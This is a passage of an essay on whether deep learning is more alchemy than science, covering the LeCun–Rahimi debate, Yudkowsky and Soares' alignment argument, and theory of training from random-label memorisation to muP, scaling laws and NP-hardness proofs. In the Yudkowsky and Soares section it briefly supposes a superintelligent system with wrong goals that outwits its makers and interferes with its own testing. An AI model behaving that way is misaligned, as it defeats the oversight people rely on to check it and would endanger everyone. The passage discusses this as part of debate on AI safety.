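| Telescope, 1608 | Optics | Medieval work on light and vision; Kepler's account of the telescope, 1611 |
| Steam engine, 1712 | Thermodynamics | Air pressure, 1640s |
| Aeroplane, 1903 | Aerodynamics | Equations of fluid motion, 1845 |
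| Radio, 1895 | Information theory, 1948 | Maxwell's equations, 1865 |
| Electronic computer, 1940s | Computer science | Turing's theory of computation, 1936 |

Whether theory came late depends on which theory is meant. Radio came long before information theory, which explains how much data a noisy channel can carry, but well after Maxwell's equations. Harvard Magazine's *Neural-Network Pioneer Yann LeCun on AI and Physics* (2019) reports LeCun saying that Galileo used the telescope long before scientists understood optics. Only two years after Galileo first used one, however, Johannes Kepler explained how its lenses form an image, though he lacked the exact law by which glass bends light.

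LeCun also warned in his reply that machine-learning researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because nobody could guarantee that training would succeed. They turned to methods whose error has no false low points where training can get stuck. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

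Much of this is true. LeCun's own networks were reading a substantial share of American bank cheques by about 2000, while most of the field worked on other methods. Proofs that training even tiny networks is NP-hard, the earliest from 1988, seemed to justify the neglect. But demands for guarantees were probably only part of the reason for it. Researchers also had less data and much slower computers than they do now, and on many tasks the rival methods worked as well or better.

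LeCun's warning doesn't address Rahimi's proposal, because Rahimi never asked people to give up methods that work. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) makes this objection but agrees with LeCun that tricks, experiments and theory all have a place in engineering. Rahimi had given LeCun some excuse by talking about the "rigor police", a phrase he and Recht later explained as a metaphor for a researcher's inner critic.

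After Rahimi's answer, LeCun agreed that simple, general theorems would be good to have, but added that there might never be any specific to neural networks, just as the Navier–Stokes equations have no general solution that anyone can write down. He gave the motion of three bodies under gravity as another example. This is an important qualification to the explanation he made famous, that deep learning is poorly understood because it is young. His point need not count against a theory of average behavior, since even turbulent flow has regular averages.

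LeCun developed his view in *The Epistemology of Deep Learning*, a talk he gave in February 2019 at a workshop on the alchemy question. According to the abstract published by the Institute for Advanced Study, he described trial and error as legitimate but inefficient, and said the challenge was to develop "the equivalent of thermodynamics for learning and intelligence". He also cautioned that general theories have limited practical consequences.

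By 2026 LeCun was putting more weight on prediction without explanation. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that some properties of materials cannot usefully be reduced to a few equations, and that trained networks can predict them directly from data. He calls how intelligence arises from interacting neurons a philosophical question. He still admires laws that leave out detail, such as the one relating a gas's pressure to its volume and temperature.

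### Barak on street lights

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied in 2018 with *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*. He agreed that engineers should not limit themselves to methods that have a theory. He recalled that Jack Edmonds, who helped define what counts as a fast algorithm, had warned against letting such a definition hold back useful algorithms.

But Barak thought the street light was a sensible place to start if the goal is to understand the terrain and not just find the keys. Researchers can study the simplest case first and then extend what they learn. Nobody would use Rahimi's two-layer network in a product, for example, but it is simple enough for an experiment to show whether training has reached a minimum.

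Barak also compares cryptography before the work of Claude Shannon and of Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman to alchemy. Unlike most of LeCun's examples, cryptography shows why a long record of success can be poor evidence, since a cipher may seem secure for years only because nobody has found the right attack.

### The argument in steps

LeCun's reply amounts to the following argument:

1. Artefacts have almost always come before the theory that explains them.
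2. This happens because theorists study simple phenomena, and take up a complex one only when it becomes important in practice.
3. Deep learning became important in practice only recently.
4. Researchers who refuse to use methods that lack a theory can lose years of progress, as they did with neural networks.
5. Therefore the lack of a theory of deep learning is normal, and is no reason to condemn the field or give up its methods.

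Many artefacts worked for decades before anyone could explain them, which is enough to show, as LeCun argues, that missing theory is normal. His "almost always" is too strong, since theory came before radio, the laser and the nuclear reactor, but "often" would be enough for his argument.

LeCun's list doesn't support the further conclusion, which people often draw, that a theory of deep learning will come, because it leaves out everything that still has no theory. His point about theorists explains why they start late but gives no reason to think they will succeed. Turbulence still lacks a complete theory, even though it has mattered to engineers for well over a century and many excellent theorists have worked on it.

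LeCun's explanation will also become less convincing the longer a theory takes, because deep learning's obvious practical importance has given theorists a motive to study it since about 2012.

Showing that a theory will arrive in time to be useful is even harder, because that depends on when people need it. An engineer who wants to avoid costly trial runs needs a theory before trial and error finds a good design, and a government that wants to know whether a system is safe to release needs one before the release. Kepler explained the telescope within a few years of its invention, while thermodynamics came more than a century after the steam engine. Precedents that far apart are little help in predicting whether a theory will meet a particular deadline.

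### Whether earlier engineers knew more

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who studies the ethics of machine learning, objected in 2023 that LeCun's examples are misleading. He told VentureBeat that earlier engineers built on natural science and so understood the mechanisms they were using. Someone who knows how to dam a stream, for example, also knows what damming a river will take. In his view, large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are so big that no one knows how to investigate them scientifically. He thinks deep learning grew out of a comparison with neurons in the brain, without a clear idea of what intelligence is.

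Gilbert is right that the inventors LeCun cites often had some science to draw on, but he overstates how common this was. Dyers had no theory of molecules, and Newcomen had no theory of heat. Even dams are a doubtful example, since the Egyptians built a large one more than four thousand years before 1925, when Karl Terzaghi published a theory of how water weakens soil.

His point about size is more persuasive. The force of water on each metre of a dam's length grows with the square of the depth, so a dam twice as high must resist four times the force. Engineers can calculate this before they build. Developers who build a network ten times larger than the last one may be able to forecast its average error, but they have no comparable theory from which to derive what new abilities it will have.

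Gilbert also says that many younger researchers, especially at companies building language models, care more about creating superintelligent machines than about science. If so, LeCun's comparison is somewhat weaker, because Watt's successors wanted to know why engines behaved as they did. But Gilbert offers little evidence about what most young researchers want, and chemistry developed partly from the work of people who hoped to make gold.

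### Designed parts and trained parts

Newcomen chose the parts of his engine for a purpose, but a network's developers choose only its layers, its training rule and its data. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said in a talk in May 2023 that "what we build is a process which builds the thing". He himself compared the process to alchemy, and said that one could study the mysterious result for years.

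Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put great weight on this difference. A chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is titled "Grown, Not Crafted". On the book's website, in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they contrast trained networks with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's engineers could say what every number in it meant and predict with some confidence what would happen if they changed one.

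They also describe a demonstration by the research group Transluce, which examined a small language model that had ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. Some of the units most active during this answer usually responded to dates, the attacks of 11 September or Bible verses, and 9.11 comes after 9.9 as a date or verse number. When the researchers suppressed the units for dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the work, but he and Soares point out that such a fault would have been trivial to find in a five-line program.

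One reply is that chemists did not design their substances either. Perkin made mauve by accident, and chemists eventually worked out its structure. Something can therefore be understandable even though nobody chose its parts, so training alone does not make a network impossible to understand.

But chemists had an advantage because every molecule of a pure compound has the same structure, so an explanation of how aspirin works holds for every tablet. Developers who retrain a network from different random weights end up with different trained weights, and sometimes they can't reproduce a result even when they try to repeat everything exactly. An explanation of one model may therefore have to be partly redone for the next. How much can be reused depends on whether different networks develop the same internal features, which only experiments can show.

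Researchers also have an advantage that chemists lacked, because they can read and alter every number in a network. Yudkowsky and Soares take a gloomy view of this, since biochemists understand organs far better than anyone understands AI models, even without being able to read the position of every atom in an organ. They attribute this gap partly to the age and funding of biochemistry and partly to the difficulty of networks, so they partly accept both explanations.

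### Whether there is time to wait

Yudkowsky and Soares use the alchemy comparison to argue against patience. In another chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science", they apply it to AI companies' work on alignment, the problem of making very capable systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They believe that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so a science of alignment that arrived afterwards would be useless.

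This argument doesn't require networks to be impossible to understand. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "Probably" to the question of whether intelligence is understandable in principle. They guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. They doubt it will catch up at its current pace, because each generation of models is much more complex than the last.

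They also complain that some people have declared the problem solved. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the difficulty of seeing how AI models reach their answers. By their account, LeCun and the programmer John Carmack signed the statement, though Carmack later called it clearly incorrect. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false.

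Critics of the book have mostly attacked its forecast of catastrophe and said less about alchemy. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, points to failed predictions of disaster, including Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, though he adds that someone with such a record can still be right. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose company works on automating jobs with AI, object that the book offers little empirical evidence. A review in Lawfare calls its thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

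That last objection matters most for the comparison with alchemy. Practitioners in an immature field can't explain their results or predict which methods will fail, but they won't necessarily fail at a particular task. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast modern doctors, who can easily prevent rabies soon after a bite, with people in an immature field, who would have no chance of doing so. Yet Louis Pasteur gave a bitten boy a rabies vaccine in 1885, before anyone knew what a virus was.

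Pasteur first experimented on animals, where his failures killed no people. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers of a superintelligent machine will get no such practice, because methods that work on weaker systems may fail on one able to outwit its makers. Many of their critics expect to learn enough from the weaker systems. The history of alchemy can't settle this disagreement, because no alchemist made a substance that could interfere with its own testing.

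## The search for a theory of training, 2014 to 2026

A year before Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy, his co-author Ben Recht and four other researchers helped show how little the existing theory explained. They trained image classifiers on meaningless data, and the classifiers learned it perfectly.

### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs. They replaced every label with one drawn at random, so one ship might be labelled a frog and the next a horse. Nothing in a photograph helps to predict such a label, so a network can only memorise it. They also tried ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They did not change the learning rate or other settings.

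The table shows the percentage of images each network classified correctly, without any of the usual measures against memorising.

| Network | True labels, training images | True labels, new images | Random labels, training images | Random labels, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network with three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
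| Inception v3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing on new images, as expected. Surprisingly, they still fitted the training images very well, and took only slightly longer to do so than networks trained on true labels. Networks could even memorise labels for pictures made of pure noise.

This was a problem for the theory of generalisation, which is about how well a trained system does on examples it has not seen. Its standard guarantees have this form:

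error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + penalty

The penalty is larger when the network can represent a richer set of functions. One measure of richness, Rademacher complexity, is how closely those functions can match random labels, on a scale from about 0 for guesswork to 1 for a perfect match. The experiment came close to measuring this directly, and the result was close to 1. With a penalty that large, the guarantee only limits the error rate to at most 100 per cent, which is true of any network.

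Another measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the functions can label in every possible way. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which they cropped to 2,352 numbers each, that is 102,352 weights, fewer than the 1.2 million in the smallest network they trained.

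A third approach, uniform stability, measures how much the trained network can change when one training example is replaced. This measure does not depend on the labels, so it is the same for a network that learned something and one that memorised noise.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the result is so awkward. If these networks could in effect represent only simple functions, they would have fitted the random labels badly, but their training error was close to zero.

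Engineers have ways to discourage memorising. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at each step, dropout switches off random units, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the images. Inception v3 got 77.84 per cent of new ImageNet images right with all three, and 59.80 per cent without them. But even the lower figure is about 600 times better than guessing. The network also memorised 91 per cent of the random labels even with dropout and weight decay.

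Training may favour solutions with small weights. This is provable for models with no hidden layer, where training that starts from zero ends at the smallest weights that fit the data. But small weights don't reliably mean good predictions. Zhang and colleagues fitted such a model to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When they processed the images first, the overall size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390, while the error on new digits halved.

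*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from the experiment only that guarantees based solely on a network's design are usually too weak. Guarantees can also take account of the data and the weights that training produces. In the PAC-Bayes approach, researchers choose a spread of likely weights before they see the data, and the guarantee weakens the further training departs from it. This approach has produced informative guarantees for networks of the size people train on MNIST. That is progress, but those networks are tiny by current standards, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* still treats the success of networks that fit their training data perfectly as a puzzle.

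### A network simple enough to solve

Other theorists started with networks so simple that they could calculate the whole course of training. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) removed the ReLUs, leaving a deep linear network. Such a network can compute only what a single layer can, just as multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6. But it learns differently from a single layer, because the correction to each weight depends on the weights in the other layers.

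Consider one input, one hidden unit and one output, connected by weights a and b. The network multiplies its input by u = ab, and the right multiplier is s. If a and b start equal and the steps are small, u changes at a rate given by

τ × du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Here τ sets the timescale, and a higher learning rate makes it shorter. Learning is slow while u is near zero because each weight receives its correction through the other, which is also near zero. It speeds up as both grow, then slows again as u approaches s. The time u takes to go from u₀ to u_f is

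t = (τ/2s) × ln[u_f(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u_f))]

Larger linear networks obey the same equation under certain conditions. The data then separate into patterns, each linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs, and s is the strength of the link. Suppose one pattern has strength 4 and another strength 1. In the network, both start at 0.01, and we measure how long each takes to reach 90 per cent of its final value.

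- Strong pattern: t = (τ/8) × ln[3.6 × 3.99 / (0.01 × 0.4)] = (τ/8) × ln 3,591 ≈ 1.02τ
- Weak pattern: t = (τ/2) × ln[0.9 × 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.1)] = (τ/2) × ln 891 ≈ 3.40τ

The network learns the strong pattern about 3.3 times sooner than the weak one. The ratio is less than four because the strong pattern has further to grow from the same starting point. When the strong pattern reaches 90 per cent, the weak one is still at 7 per cent, so the error drops sharply, levels off, and later drops again.

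This probably explains much of why training almost stalled in Rahimi's two-layer network without ReLUs. By this formula, a pattern 100,000 times weaker than another takes very roughly 100,000 times as long to learn.

The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs of equal spread, and starting weights chosen so that the patterns don't interfere. Saxe and colleagues tested it on 32 artificial items with 1,000 features each, related to one another like members of a family tree. Linear networks that started from ordinary small random weights followed the predicted curves fairly closely. So did a network with nonlinear units, though the researchers warned this agreement probably depended on the task.

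Theorists have since found that ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complicated ones. But they have no general solution for networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights. Simon and colleagues put finding one first on their list of open problems.

### Infinitely wide networks

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) kept the nonlinear units and simplified the problem by letting the number of units in each hidden layer grow without limit. Physicists similarly derive the gas laws for an infinite number of molecules and then apply them to a real bottle of gas.

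If a hidden layer has n units and the network divides their combined output by √n, each weight has to move by only about 1/√n to change the result by a fixed amount. That is 0.1 with 100 units and 0.001 with a million. As the layer gets wider, each weight's movement becomes negligible, but there are more weights, so together they can still change the result by the same amount.

Training is much easier to analyze when the weights barely move, because the network then behaves almost like a linear approximation of itself, and a function called a kernel describes its training. The kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a correction made for example x′ changes the output for example x. If K(x, x′) is half of K(x′, x′), a step that raises the output for x′ by 0.2 also raises the output for x by 0.1.

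Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel, which changes during training in an ordinary network, stays fixed in their infinite-width limit. They also showed how to calculate it from the network's design and the spread of its starting weights. If the inputs all have the same length and the units are not too simple, the training error then shrinks to zero. For decades, critics of neural networks had wanted a proof that training does not get stuck, and now there was one, at least for these networks.

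Hidden units that barely change learn very little. In a useful image classifier, hidden units learn to respond to things like edges and wheels, but in this limit they still respond to whatever their random starting weights made them respond to.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, demonstrated the loss of feature learning with Word2Vec, a method that gives each word a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. In the fixed-kernel limit, the lists for American cities and states were scattered essentially at random, whereas in another infinite-width limit the cities and the states formed separate groups.

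This other limit comes from dividing the output by roughly n instead of √n. Each unit then has less influence, so its weights have to change by an amount that doesn't vanish as n grows. Yang and Hu considered a broad family of ways to scale the weights and learning rates with width. They proved that if training neither diverges nor stands still, the infinite network either learns features or has a fixed kernel, but not both.

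The same contrast appears in networks of ordinary size. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 hidden units was trained to match one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights moved far and lined up with those of the smaller network. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights hardly moved, but the error fell anyway.

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the usual view that features do not evolve in the fixed-kernel limit. It argues that, under a suitable definition of features, many vanishingly small changes can add up to features that do evolve. Jacot and colleagues had also noted that the units' collective change is significant. The disagreement is partly about how to define features, but the limit's poor performance on Word2Vec is a practical failing under either definition.

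Fixed-kernel theory is still useful. Given the structure of the data, it accurately predicts the error of networks that stay close to their linear approximations. There is some evidence that language models stay close to theirs during fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use. For networks that learn features, the theory tends to overestimate how much data they need.

### Tuning a small model to set up a large one

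The infinite-width work led to the theory's best-known practical result. Before training a model, engineers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the spread of the starting weights. Training a large model many times to find good values is too expensive, so engineers would like to find them on a small model and copy them to the large one.

With the usual methods, a learning rate tuned on a narrow network often fails on a wide one. In one test on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate changed about tenfold as the width grew from 256 to 8,192 units, and the narrow network's best rate worked very badly on the wide one. Yang, Hu and colleagues explain why in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), using another network without ReLUs.

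The network has one input, n hidden units and one output. The weights into the hidden units are around 1 in size, and the weights out of them are around 1/√n. One training step adds θ times each incoming weight to the matching outgoing weight, and θ times each outgoing weight to the matching incoming weight, where θ depends on the error. The output now includes θ times the sum of the squares of the incoming weights, which is about θn. That is 256θ for the narrow network (n = 256) and 8,192θ for the wide one (n = 8,192), so a step that suits the narrow network is 32 times too big for the wide one.

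A lower learning rate for the whole network would stop this, but some layers would then hardly learn. The solution is to give each layer its own rate. Suppose the outgoing weights start at around 1/n and have a learning rate proportional to 1/n, while the incoming weights have a rate proportional to n. One step then changes the output by about 2θ at any width. Yang and Hu call their general version of this scheme the maximal update parametrisation, or μP.

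*Tensor Programs V* reports large savings in compute from tuning a small model and copying its settings to a large one. The researchers tuned a model with 13 million parameters and used its settings to train BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. The whole search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once, and the resulting model outperformed the published one. They also tuned a 40-million-parameter model to find settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. That search took 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model. The large model outperformed the published 6.7-billion version and roughly matched one twice its size.

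Some of the improvement in the GPT-3 comparison may have nothing to do with tuning, because the new model also used more precise arithmetic and a different way of representing the positions of words. The researchers meant to retrain the original with the same representation, but by mistake they didn't. These differences don't affect the finding that the search took little compute.

They also did not know why the method is so useful. It is useful only if the best learning rate stabilizes at a width where the network still improves as it gets wider, because otherwise nobody would need the large model. Their experiments showed that the learning rate does stabilize by then. Simon and colleagues cite later work suggesting that the best settings depend on a few summary statistics of the network, which stabilize at relatively small widths.

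Later research found that the theory behind μP only partly explains why it works. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) finds that the theory's central assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, learning rates carry over best when the strength of weight decay doesn't depend on the learning rate.

*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the method to networks with more layers and to different batch sizes. But the best settings for a short training run still need adjusting for a longer one, which matters because large models usually train on more data than the small ones used to tune them.

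### Scaling laws that nobody can derive

Engineers can also predict how well a large model will do from the results of small ones. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that the error of language models falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power used. For the number of parameters N, provided the other two are plentiful, they found

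error ∝ 1/N^0.076

so every tenfold increase in size cuts the error by about 16 per cent. The error here is a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, usually called the loss.

Like Mendeleev's periodic law, these scaling laws can mislead. The 2020 results implied that developers with more computing power should spend most of it on bigger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the amount of training data should grow as fast as the model. Their 70-billion-parameter model did better than a 280-billion-parameter model trained with a similar amount of computing power.

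Several theories could explain why the error follows a power law. In a simple one, the examples fill a space with d dimensions, and the error on a new example is proportional to its distance from the nearest training example. Halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples, so the error falls as the power law 1/D^(1/d), where D is the amount of data. With ten dimensions, halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data. To predict the exponent this way, one would have to know the number of dimensions of language in advance.

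Other explanations start from how common different kinds of task are in the data, and the network's design and training rule may also matter. Simon and colleagues concede that no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks and data, though they cite some recent progress. They think the regularity of the laws strongly suggests a simple explanation.

### Step size and curvature

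Theorists have done better at explaining how the learning rate affects the path of training. Training moves downhill on a landscape whose height is the error. If the error at position w along one direction is ½λw², a valley with curvature λ, then the slope is λw, and a step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w.

With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a curvature of λ = 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5. Starting from 1, w goes to −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125, and approaches the minimum at 0. With λ = 22, each step multiplies w by −1.2, so it goes to −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73, moving further from the minimum each time. The steps converge only if the curvature is below 2/η, which here is 20. One would therefore expect engineers to need a learning rate small enough to keep the curvature below 2/η throughout training.

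In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found otherwise when they trained several networks on CIFAR-10, using all the examples at every step. The curvature in the steepest direction rose to about 2/η and stayed there while the error kept falling. They called this the edge of stability.

Alex Damian and colleagues worked out why the curvature stops rising. Suppose the valley widens along its length, so that λ depends on the position z. When w swings from side to side, the error ½λw² is lower where the valley is wider, so training also moves towards the wider part. This push is proportional to w², so bigger swings drive training more strongly towards lower curvature, which makes the swings shrink again.

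In 2025 Cohen and colleagues separated the training path into a smooth average motion and the swings around it. They showed that, for several training rules, the smooth part closely follows ordinary downhill motion plus a penalty for curvature, whose strength depends partly on the learning rate. According to Simon and colleagues, this account describes the whole course of training in realistic networks, and its quantitative predictions closely match experiments.

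This is a good example of the kind of theory they want, because researchers first measured a regularity and then derived it. However, it applies to training that uses every example at every step, whereas large models train on small batches. Nobody has a good quantitative explanation of why the curvature of the loss rises in realistic networks, or why flatter regions of the loss sometimes give better results on new data.

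### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026, revised that November) that such results are the beginnings of one theory. They offer five lines of evidence: networks that theorists can solve exactly, informative limits such as infinite width, simple laws such as the scaling laws, a growing understanding of hyperparameters, and behaviour common to networks of very different designs. As an example of the last, they cite image generators with different designs that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

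These five lines of research overlap considerably. For example, the success with hyperparameters came largely from the infinite-width work. The scaling laws show that there is something regular to explain, but not that anyone can explain it.

They propose the name "learning mechanics", after branches of physics such as statistical mechanics. Physicists learned a great deal from systems they could solve, such as a mass on a spring, and from quantities that stay constant during motion. Training has such quantities too. In the network with two weights a and b, a² − b² never changes if the steps are small enough. If a starts at 0.3 and b at 0.1, a² − b² stays at 0.08 however much a and b grow.

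The reason is that the network has a continuous symmetry. Doubling a and halving b, for example, leaves its output unchanged. Continuous symmetries lead to conserved quantities in physics too. The weights into and out of a ReLU have the same symmetry, so networks with ReLUs have similar conserved quantities. Ordinary training uses larger steps and small batches, which change these quantities slightly and predictably.

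The comparison is weaker for the data. Newton could write the force of gravity in one line, but a network's weights change according to its errors on millions of photographs or sentences, and nobody has a short description of that data. Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among their open problems.

They also respond to the objection that theorists have tried for decades without success. They argue that far more people now work on the problem, and that quick experiments have turned it from a branch of mathematics into an empirical science. They accept that current theory deals with objects much simpler than a chatbot and that a theory of a whole language model will take a long time, but they point to theories of small parts, such as μP and some newer training rules.

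Another doubt is whether people should work on a theory at all, since AI systems may understand themselves before we do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, and that a breakthrough is more likely to come from scientists working with AI than from AI alone. They add that people who must oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand.

Their second point is a forecast, and they give little argument for it. Whether it comes true would not much affect the youth explanation, which requires only that a theory can be found, by people or by AI. A theory discovered by an AI system and then taught to students would support that explanation. If AI systems could predict the course of training only through calculations that no person could follow, engineers would still benefit, but the intractability explanation would look stronger.

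Simon and colleagues write that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science". They acknowledge that they can't explain why some training rules, such as Adam, consistently beat simpler ones on language models. They also acknowledge that nobody has made precise, let alone proved, the assumption many theorists make that real networks approximate infinite ones. They consider a theory that tracks individual parameters in practical systems "all but hopeless".

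### How much the theory has delivered

The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan was sympathetic to their argument but not convinced. In *Quick Paper Review*, he writes that they make a stronger case that some theory will emerge than that it will be broad or useful. He thinks most of the work so far explains facts that people already knew. He accepts μP as the notable exception, but adds that people can find such rules through experiments or simple toy models.

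He also reports that the deep-learning engineers he has talked to don't find this kind of academic theory useful for large language models. That is anecdotal, and engineers may use a rule without caring where it came from. Still, the best published evidence that the theory is useful, the savings in *Tensor Programs V*, comes from a few models that were small by 2026 standards.

His complaint about explaining known facts is only partly fair. Yang and Hu derived how the highest usable learning rate should change with width before they tested it, and the tests confirmed it. Explaining known facts is also a normal part of a new science, as when Dalton explained the fixed proportions that Proust had measured. But predictions are more persuasive, and correctly predicting the scaling exponent for a new kind of data would be as impressive as Mendeleev's prediction of gallium's density.

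Chan also objects to the title. Learning mechanics isn't meant to identify the algorithm that any particular network has learned, so it couldn't be used to audit one. He argues that even if it succeeds completely, it will fall short of a scientific theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues leave the task of finding those algorithms to mechanistic interpretability, so the dispute is mostly over whether the title is too broad.

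One reader replied to Chan that the theory of 2026 is fairly impressive but explains little about the best language models. If a good theory of the learning process can't explain them, the reader argued, the explanation must lie mainly in the data. The reader compared this to neuroscience, where knowing how single neurons work helps show how much of the brain's complexity comes from their organisation.

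Chan answered that the theory of 2016 was sophisticated too, and that the random-label experiment had already shown that the data matter. He asked why an adequate explanation should exist at all. He also denied that data could be the full explanation, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data.

The results of Zhang and colleagues support both. When they changed only the labels, the accuracy of their small Inception network on new images fell from high to chance level. When trained on the true labels, their plain network with three hidden layers and slightly more weights was much less accurate on new images than Inception.

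## Proofs that questions about networks are intractable, 1988 to 2026

Finding weights that fit a given set of examples is NP-hard in general, and computer scientists had proved this by 1988 even for networks with only three units. They have since proved similar results about checking and explaining trained networks. These theorems are the firmest support for the intractability explanation, because they don't depend on how long anyone has been trying. But they concern the hardest possible cases, and it is less clear what they imply about the networks people actually train. Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers, for example, had little trouble memorising 50,000 random labels.

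### Training a network with three units

In 1987 Stephen Judd asked how hard it is to tell whether a network of fixed design has weights that give the right output for every example in a training set. He proved that this problem, which he called loading, is NP-complete, which means it is NP-hard but a proposed answer can be checked quickly, here by running the network on the examples. According to Honavar's *Book Review* (1992) of Judd's later book, loading stays NP-complete even if the network only has to get 67 per cent of the examples right, or if there are only three examples.

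Judd's networks had irregular connections, and their number of hidden units grew with the number of inputs, so these odd designs could have been the reason training was intractable. Blum and Rivest ruled this out in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988). Their network has two hidden units and one output unit. All three are yes-or-no threshold units, the kind that cannot compute exclusive-or alone, and only the number of on-off inputs can grow.

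Their proof turns another NP-complete problem into a training set. Suppose a wedding has two tables and a list of groups, such as old school friends, that must each be split between the tables. Deciding whether such a seating plan exists is NP-complete once groups can have three or more members. In a smaller example, the guests are Ann, Bob and Cat, and the groups are Ann with Bob, and Bob with Cat. Each guest gets one input. The network must output "no" for each guest alone, and "yes" for each group and for an empty room.

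One plan seats Ann and Cat at table 1 and Bob at table 2. This plan gives hidden unit 1 weights of −1 for Ann and Cat and 3 for Bob, and hidden unit 2 weights of −1 for Bob and 3 for Ann and Cat. Each hidden unit produces a yes if its total is above −½, and the output unit produces a yes if both hidden units do.

| Guests present | Total in unit 1 | Total in unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | Yes |
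| Ann | −1 | 3 | No |
| Bob | 3 | −1 | No |
| Cat | −1 | 3 | No |
| Ann and Bob | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Bob and Cat | 2 | 2 | Yes |

The translation also works in reverse. Suppose we have weights that fit all the examples, with an output unit that outputs yes only when both hidden units do. (Blum and Rivest add three inputs and six examples to force this.) For each guest alone, at least one hidden unit must output no, so we seat the guest at that unit's table. If a whole group sat at table 1, unit 1 would reject each member alone. Unit 1 accepts an empty room, so its threshold is below zero, and each member's weight must be at or below that threshold. These negative weights add up to something lower still, so unit 1 would reject the group too. But the right answer for a group is yes, so no group can sit entirely at one table.

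A method that always found perfect weights quickly would therefore solve every such seating problem quickly, and through these every other problem in NP. In the 1990s other researchers proved a similar theorem for a three-unit network whose hidden units respond gradually instead of switching between yes and no, though loading is trivial for some other smooth responses.

### What the training theorems left open

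Blum and Rivest concluded that using simple or regular networks is not enough to avoid the difficulty of training. They pointed out that a task that is hard for one network may be easy for another, and they did not conclude that every training set is hard.

One of their own results illustrates this. Training is still NP-complete when the output unit computes the exclusive-or of the two hidden units, provided the inputs can take three values instead of two. But the exclusive-or is 1 exactly when one hidden unit's total is above its threshold and the other's is below. Subtracting each threshold from its total and multiplying the two differences gives a number that is negative in just those cases. This number is a weighted sum of single inputs and products of two inputs, plus a constant. A single unit that also receives those products can therefore do the same job, and there is a fast method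 for finding its weights. With 100 on-off inputs, this adds 4,950 products to the unit's inputs.

Making the network larger can also remove the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples, so the answer to Judd's question is always yes for such a network. Their proof shows how to find the weights. Loading is hard when a network has barely enough weights for its task. Large language models usually have fewer weights than their training text has words, but nobody expects them to predict every word correctly.

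Honavar also objected that Judd's theorems measure difficulty by the size of the network and the number of examples, and ignore regularities in the data. Pictures of real objects might be much easier to learn than random dots, because similar pictures of objects usually need similar outputs.

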